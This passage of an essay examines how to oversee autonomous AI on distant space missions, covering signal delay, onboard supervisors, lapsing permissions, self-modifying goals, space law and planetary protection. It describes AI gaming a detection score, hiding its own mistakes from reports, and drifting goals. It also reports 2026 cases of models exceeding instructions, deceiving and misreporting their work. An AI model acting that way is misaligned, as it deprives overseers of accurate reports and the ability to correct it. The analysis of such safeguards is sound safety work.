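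By the 3 / T rule, engineers would need about 1,400 years of tests with no failures to be 95 per cent confident that a craft has at least a 90 per cent chance of running for 50 years without a fatal random fault. They could run 100 copies for 14 years instead, but none would be old enough to show what wears out after 40 years.

An interstellar probe could continue its own tests during the flight, and people could send corrections that would reach it before it arrived. It could rehearse its arrival in simulation as often as its power supply allowed. But the arrival would be the first real test of the arrival software, which would be running on hardware that had aged for decades.

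## Giving an AI authority over a mission that Earth cannot supervise in time

An AI that runs a distant mission could go wrong in three ways. It may not be capable enough for the job, it may pursue an aim that people stated badly, or its aims may change after launch. Making the AI more capable solves only the first problem. If its aim is bad, a more capable AI pursues it more effectively.

The AI on a Neptune orbiter could have the right aim and still fail through lack of ability. While trying to get into orbit, it might mistake a harmless pressure surge for a leak and shut down the engine, and the craft would then fly past the planet. Better sensors, more testing or a rule that keeps the engine running would help.

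A probe searching for life could contaminate its samples and report false detections because its scoring rule rewards both. Suppose its software earns a point for every detection it reports. One sample in 1,000 contains life, and the detector responds to 99 per cent of those samples but also to 1 per cent of the lifeless ones. Out of 10,000 samples, it will respond to about 10 with life and 100 without. Reporting all of them earns about 110 points, and checking which are real would not raise the score. Cleaning the drill would not raise it either, because cleaning takes time, while traces of an earlier sample or microbes from Earth can only add detections.

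Deducting points for false reports helps only if something on the craft can identify which reports are false. Engineers could mix sealed tubes of sterile material in with the samples and deduct points whenever the software reports life in a sterile tube. This works only if the software cannot tell the sterile tubes from the real samples.

A probe on a 42-year flight to Proxima Centauri could arrive with different goals from those it had at launch. Its software might rewrite itself, or radiation might damage the memory that stores its goals. Tests before launch provide little evidence about goals that change later.

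If a spacecraft keeps sending false reports of life, people on Earth may not know whether the cause is a poor detector, a bad scoring rule or a change in the spacecraft's goal. Each needs a different correction.

### How delay weakens control

Suppose a lander starts drilling with a dirty drill. Let r be the number of holes it drills per hour, d the signal delay, and h the time people need to notice the problem and decide to stop it. By the time the stop command arrives, the number of contaminated holes is about:

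r × (2d + h)

The table assumes one hole an hour, a day for people to react, and uninterrupted contact.

| Place | Contaminated holes before the command arrives |
|---|---|
| Moon | 24 |
| Mars, farthest | 25 |
| Neptune | 32 |
| Proxima Centauri | About 74,000 |

Quicker checks on Earth would help within the solar system, where people's reaction time causes most of the delay, but they would make almost no difference at Proxima Centauri, where a signal takes more than four years to travel each way.

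A craft's situation may also change before a correction reaches it. A command to reverse two metres could free a rover stuck in sand, but if the rover has since driven on, the command could send it over a ledge. Engineers can attach a condition so that the rover reverses only if it is still in the same place. For a craft at Proxima Centauri, the conditions would have to cover more than eight years of possible changes.

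Commands from Earth can be wrong, too. In November 1982, controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new software for charging its batteries. The software overwrote data that the lander used to aim its antenna, and they never heard from the lander again. A more capable AI might have spotted the mistake and refused the command, but an AI with that power could also refuse correct commands.

People on Earth also know only what the craft transmits. If the same AI runs the mission and selects the data, its reports may leave out evidence of its own mistakes. A separate recorder could send home a random sample of the AI's decisions, along with the sensor readings behind them. If 1 per cent of the decisions were bad, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The AI must have no influence over the recorder. People would still have to recognise the bad decisions in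 the sample.

### What each safeguard costs

The most dependable limits are physical. A probe with no drill cannot drill into an ocean, whatever its software does. Software limits are more flexible, but they depend on how the AI interprets its surroundings. A rule against drilling into liquid water has to specify whether a thin film of brine counts. The rule would also keep the probe away from some of the best places to look for life.

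Requiring Earth's consent slows a mission. If a lander needs three approvals in turn, for the site, the depth and the handling of the sample, the signals alone take up to 2 hours 12 minutes at Mars, 25 hours at Neptune and 25 years at Proxima Centauri. The lander could ask for all three at once, but people would then approve the later steps before seeing the results of the earlier ones. The value of their consent also depends on how well the AI describes what it plans to do.

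Engineers could instead give the craft permissions that lapse unless Earth renews them. This would eventually stop a dangerous craft that no longer received commands, but it would also stop a healthy one whose radio had failed. If a receiver has a 1 per cent chance of failing for good each year, about 40 per cent of craft would lose theirs within 50 years and then halt permanently. An interruption on Earth could also stop a healthy craft. NASA could not send commands to Voyager 2 from mid-March to late October 2020 because it was upgrading the only dish that could reach the craft, so a six-month permission would have expired before NASA could renew it.

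Renewals are also based on old information. If a craft's AI began to misbehave at Proxima Centauri, renewals would keep arriving for another eight and a half years, because Earth would have sent them before learning of the problem. A gentler rule would withdraw powers in stages. A craft that received nothing from Earth for a year might lose permission to drill, and later to move, but could always take pictures and transmit them. Designers would have to decide before launch which powers the craft could safely keep in a place nobody had seen.

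A separate supervisor on board can check the main AI's decisions without waiting for Earth. The simple monitor in the previous section enforces a few safety rules, but judging whether a research plan is sensible takes a supervisor nearly as capable as the AI it checks. Suppose the main AI makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor misses one dangerous choice in 100. If their errors are independent, one dangerous choice gets through in every 100,000 decisions. If the supervisor has the same flaw that causes half of the dangerous choices, as a second copy of the same model might, and therefore misses all of that half, about one gets through in every 2,000. The supervisor would also block some good decisions. If it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them, a mission with 10,000 decisions would lose about 100 good ones.

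An AI could also prefer reversible actions and small first steps, such as photographing a rock before touching it, or drilling one hole and checking the result before drilling ten more. But landing, braking into orbit and drilling are irreversible, so too strong a preference would keep the craft from doing its job. During a flyby, waiting is also irreversible, because the opportunity passes. The AI must also recognise which effects are permanent, such as leaving microbes in a drill hole, which refilling the hole would not undo.

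### An AI that rewrites itself

Hein and Baxter describe the safety of self-improving AI as an open research question. For a Philosopher probe, they suggest a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite itself. It could change even its utility function, the formula that scores results and so defines its aims. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) asks whether such an AI could alter itself so much that it endangered the mission or, in the long run, its creators. The question is more serious for probes that copy themselves, because each copy could inherit the change.

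There is a good argument that the machine would keep its aims. It has to prove that any change is an improvement by its present aims before making it. Suppose it values the number of samples it analyses. If it changed its formula to value photographs instead, it would analyse fewer samples, so the change would fail the test.

The argument depends on what the formula measures. If the machine maximises a number stored in its memory, it could change the number to a perfect score and would then have no reason to analyse anything. To prevent this, engineers would have to define the score in terms of the samples, which is difficult because the software's only information about the samples comes from its sensors and memory.

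A machine will also have trouble checking a more capable version of itself. If it could predict everything that version would do, it would already be as capable. It therefore needs a general proof that the new version is safe. One approach is to trust whatever the new version proves, because both use the same rules of proof. A result in logic called Löb's theorem gets in the way:

If a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", it can already prove X.

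A formal system that could prove that all its proofs are reliable could also prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this about its own proofs or those of a successor that uses the same rules. Hein and Baxter note that researchers have suggested several ways around this limit.

They also argue, too strongly, that a program must be at least as powerful as another to prove it safe. A simple program can check a proof that a far more capable one found, and a switch that cuts the drill's power works however advanced the drill's software is. The theorem is an obstacle to general guarantees, but engineers can still enforce particular limits.

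A practical compromise is to let the AI update its maps and predictions but keep its aims and limits in memory it cannot change. Learning can still change what an aim means in practice. If retraining led the software to classify certain mineral patterns as life, the same instruction to look for life would send it to different rocks. Engineers could store the original detector and compare its results with the new one's, but the original might be wrong about an unfamiliar world, which is why they would want the AI to learn.

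### Whether an isolated AI would break down

A Universe Today article suggests that an AI cut off from civilisation on a very long voyage might suffer and break down, as a person might. The article bases this on the analogy with people and on HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though it acknowledges that HAL is fiction. The passages it quotes from Ellery's paper are about repair, learning and mission complexity, and do not make this claim.

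HAL is a poor example of a lonely AI, even as fiction, because it has a crew to talk to and a radio link to Earth. In Hein and Baxter's account, HAL breaks down because it has to keep the mission's true purpose secret from the two pilots. This is a conflict between its instructions, which is closer to a badly stated aim than to loneliness.

They also discuss Vernor Vinge's "Long Shot" (1972), a story with a more realistic breakdown. During a 10,000-year voyage, failing components damage the memory of a ship's AI until it forgets its main purpose. A backup memory lets it continue.

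Some evidence supports a slow decline of this kind. Radiation flips bits, sensors drift, and a program that runs for years can build up errors in its records. Continued training can also degrade an AI. In experiments published in 2024, researchers repeatedly trained language models on text that earlier versions had written. The models lost rare information first and eventually produced nonsense. An interstellar probe would collect little new data, so an AI that kept training on its own notes might deteriorate in a similar way.

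The analogy with people is weak because engineers could switch the AI off for most of the voyage or restore it regularly from a protected copy. Restoring it would erase what it had learned since the copy was made, so the craft would have to store useful observations separately.

Researchers can run an AI through thousands of simulated days with little new information and measure whether its decisions get worse. They cannot test the combined effects of centuries of ageing on hardware and software, but Universe Today overstates the problem when it says there is no way to test how an AI would respond to such a long trip.

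### What current models show

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and that its reports on its own work were unreliable. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that OpenAI reported high levels of deception and that the model did not check back for further directions. These faults would undermine two of the safeguards above, because Earth cannot consent to an action unless the AI asks first, and it needs accurate reports to decide whether to renew a permission.

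*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar incident in which AI agents went beyond their task during an AISI test of their hacking abilities and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring, which controllers on Earth could not do for a craft at Neptune.

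AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the most advanced models, some faster than the researchers had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. A distant craft might have too little bandwidth to send all its written reasoning to Earth, but an onboard supervisor could read it if the model wrote it out.

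Some companies are writing rules for this. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would require its models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards. The draft shows what Microsoft wants from its models, but it isn't evidence of how they will behave.

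A spacecraft would need a more careful version of the shutdown rule, because the command might arrive during a braking burn. The AI would have to shut down by handing control to simpler software that could finish the burn and keep the antenna pointed at Earth. The craft would also need a way to confirm that the command was genuine.

This evidence is about general-purpose models that can write code and use many tools. Perseverance's onboard planner only arranges activities according to fixed rules, so these findings have little bearing on it. They matter more for a probe that used a general-purpose model to plan its own research. That model could also tend to exceed its instructions or misreport its work, because neither tendency depends on the model being on Earth.

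The frequency of harmful incidents is less likely to carry over to a probe. AISI gave its agents internet access and was testing their ability to hack, whereas a probe would have few other computers within reach. But OpenAI was able to withhold its model after the tests. Once a probe has launched, people can only send it new software, which may arrive too late or be rejected by the craft.

### Who is responsible under space law

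The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the state to authorise a company's mission and give it "continuing supervision", but does not define the phrase. A state could reasonably argue that it supervises a craft like Voyager 1 by reading its data and sending occasional commands, even though a signal takes two days to get there and back. That is harder to argue for AstroForge's Autonomy-1, which is meant to fly without any commands. Supervising it might amount to approving the design before launch and monitoring the flight.

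Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage the craft does on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. If the craft damages another country's spacecraft, the launching state pays only if the damage was its own fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible.

An AI is not a legal person, so if one chose a course that destroyed another country's orbiter, that country would have to find a human mistake to win compensation. The mistake might be in the design, the testing or the decision to launch. If the engineers had followed good practice, the country might get nothing. It could argue that giving so much authority to unpredictable software was itself a fault, but no court has settled the point.

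The convention covers harm to people and property. If a probe killed native microbes on another world, nobody could claim compensation for them.

### Protecting other worlds

The Outer Space Treaty also requires states to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds. COSPAR, an international scientific committee, publishes more detailed planetary protection rules. These are not legally binding in themselves, but the main space agencies follow them. COSPAR has long asked that any mission to Europa keep the chance of contaminating its ocean below 1 in 10,000.

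An autonomous craft could exceed this limit through a series of small risks. If it made 100 landings or drill holes, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of contaminating the ocean, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The software would have to keep a running total and stop when it reached the limit, even if the next site was the most promising.

Before launch, engineers decide how clean a craft must be based on what they expect it to touch. Ono and colleagues propose a single adaptable craft, and nobody would know beforehand whether it would touch liquid water, so engineers would have to clean all of it to the strictest standard. This would add to the cost and could rule out parts that cannot withstand sterilisation.

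The AI must also dispose of the craft safely. NASA steered Galileo into Jupiter in 2003 and Cassini into Saturn in 2017 so that neither could later hit a moon that might support life. The AI would have to do this while the craft still had fuel and working thrusters. If it were scored only on scientific results, it would tend to put this off, since each extra week would bring more data. A fuel reserve locked for disposal and a fixed end date would help, though they would sometimes end a healthy mission early.

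### Speaking for humanity

In 1960 the engineer Ronald Bracewell proposed that civilisations could make contact by sending intelligent probes to other stars. A probe could hold a conversation on the spot, whereas an exchange of radio messages between distant stars might take thousands of years. He suggested that a probe visiting Earth might avoid causing rivalry between nations by choosing a "competent worldwide entity" to speak through, and gave NASA as an example. But NASA belongs to one country, so choosing it could still cause rivalry.

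No person or institution has clear authority to speak for humanity either. Scientists who search for alien signals have a voluntary protocol under which nobody should reply before international consultation. A probe at Proxima Centauri would wait eight and a half years for the result. Hein and Baxter therefore recommend debating and agreeing on a policy before any such probe leaves. The policy might forbid the probe to harm the other civilisation or reveal where Earth is. Keeping Earth's location secret would be hard, because a probe has to aim its transmitter towards Earth to report anything.

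Hein and Baxter also use game theory to argue that a meeting between a probe and an alien mind would probably not be cooperative. So many sets of aims are possible that the two are unlikely to share one, and Hein and Baxter class an encounter between agents with different aims as competitive. But traders with different aims can both gain from a deal. Hein and Baxter accept that the encounter might harm neither side, and they think empathy could help.

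The most cautious policy is to observe, stay silent and ask Earth what to do. This keeps every other option open, but the probe may be unable to hide, because an engine powerful enough to stop a starship would probably be visible across the planetary system. If the aliens made contact first, they could also interpret the probe's silence as a reply.

### Children raised by machines

A seed ship would carry frozen embryos, or the genetic information to make them, and raise the first generation at another star without any human adults. Hein and Baxter think an earlier proposal to use androids with good language skills as parents may be too optimistic. Nobody fully understands what other people contribute to a child's development. Children also acquire much of their gut and skin bacteria from those around them, so the ship would have to supply these bacteria.

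Deaf children in Nicaragua developed their own sign language in the 1970s, which shows that children can create part of a culture themselves. But those children had families and teachers. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicts that a group of infants without adults would develop abnormally and die out. Android parents might prevent this, but nobody could ethically test them by raising children on Earth without human care.

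The ship's designers would also have to decide which values to teach the children. Parents pass on their religion and politics, but their children can compare these with what other adults believe. On a seed ship, one design team could shape the beliefs of an entire society. Even if the designers left values out, the children would still pick some up from how the machines behaved. Hein and Baxter cite a novel in which robots supply everything the children need, and their descendants never develop the idea of restricting the supply of goods.

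Waiting for Earth's consent would do relatively little harm here, because embryos can stay frozen. The AI could build the habitat, run it for ten years, send home the results and wait for permission before starting any pregnancy. At Proxima Centauri, waiting for the reply would add less than a decade to a project that would take many decades anyway. People on Earth could refuse if, for example, the air supply had failed twice. Once the first child was born, the project could no longer be stopped safely, and help from Earth would take decades to arrive.

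### When a remote probe endangers only itself

These safeguards may seem excessive for a machine so far from anyone. If Voyager 1's software went wrong, NASA would lose a science mission and nobody would come to harm. A probe with a camera, a radio and no lander has few ways to do damage. Its designers can reasonably accept more risk from its AI than from an AI that controls a power station, since strict limits would mainly reduce the science the probe can do.

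This is a strong argument for most flybys and orbiters. It fails when a craft can contaminate a living world, when a crew or children depend on it, when it can build more machines, or when it is a fast starship on a collision course. A 0.4-tonne probe at a tenth of the speed of light has kinetic energy equivalent to 43 megatonnes of TNT, so even a simple flyby probe needs a path that safely misses any planet that might have life.

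No one can call back an interstellar probe after launch, so the people who launch it decide for those who will be alive when it arrives and for anything that lives at its destination. They could share the decision with a later generation by programming the probe to only take pictures unless it receives permission to do more as it approaches the star. The later generation could then withhold permission, but a failed receiver would also limit the probe to taking pictures, even if they had granted it.

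Distance protects people on Earth from the AI only while it stays away. Hein and Baxter imagine an AI that explores another planetary system, learns from it and then transmits a copy of itself back to Earth. The copy would include any changes the AI had made to its aims. People could first study it on a computer with no outside connections, but they would need better ways to monitor it than AISI has for today's models.
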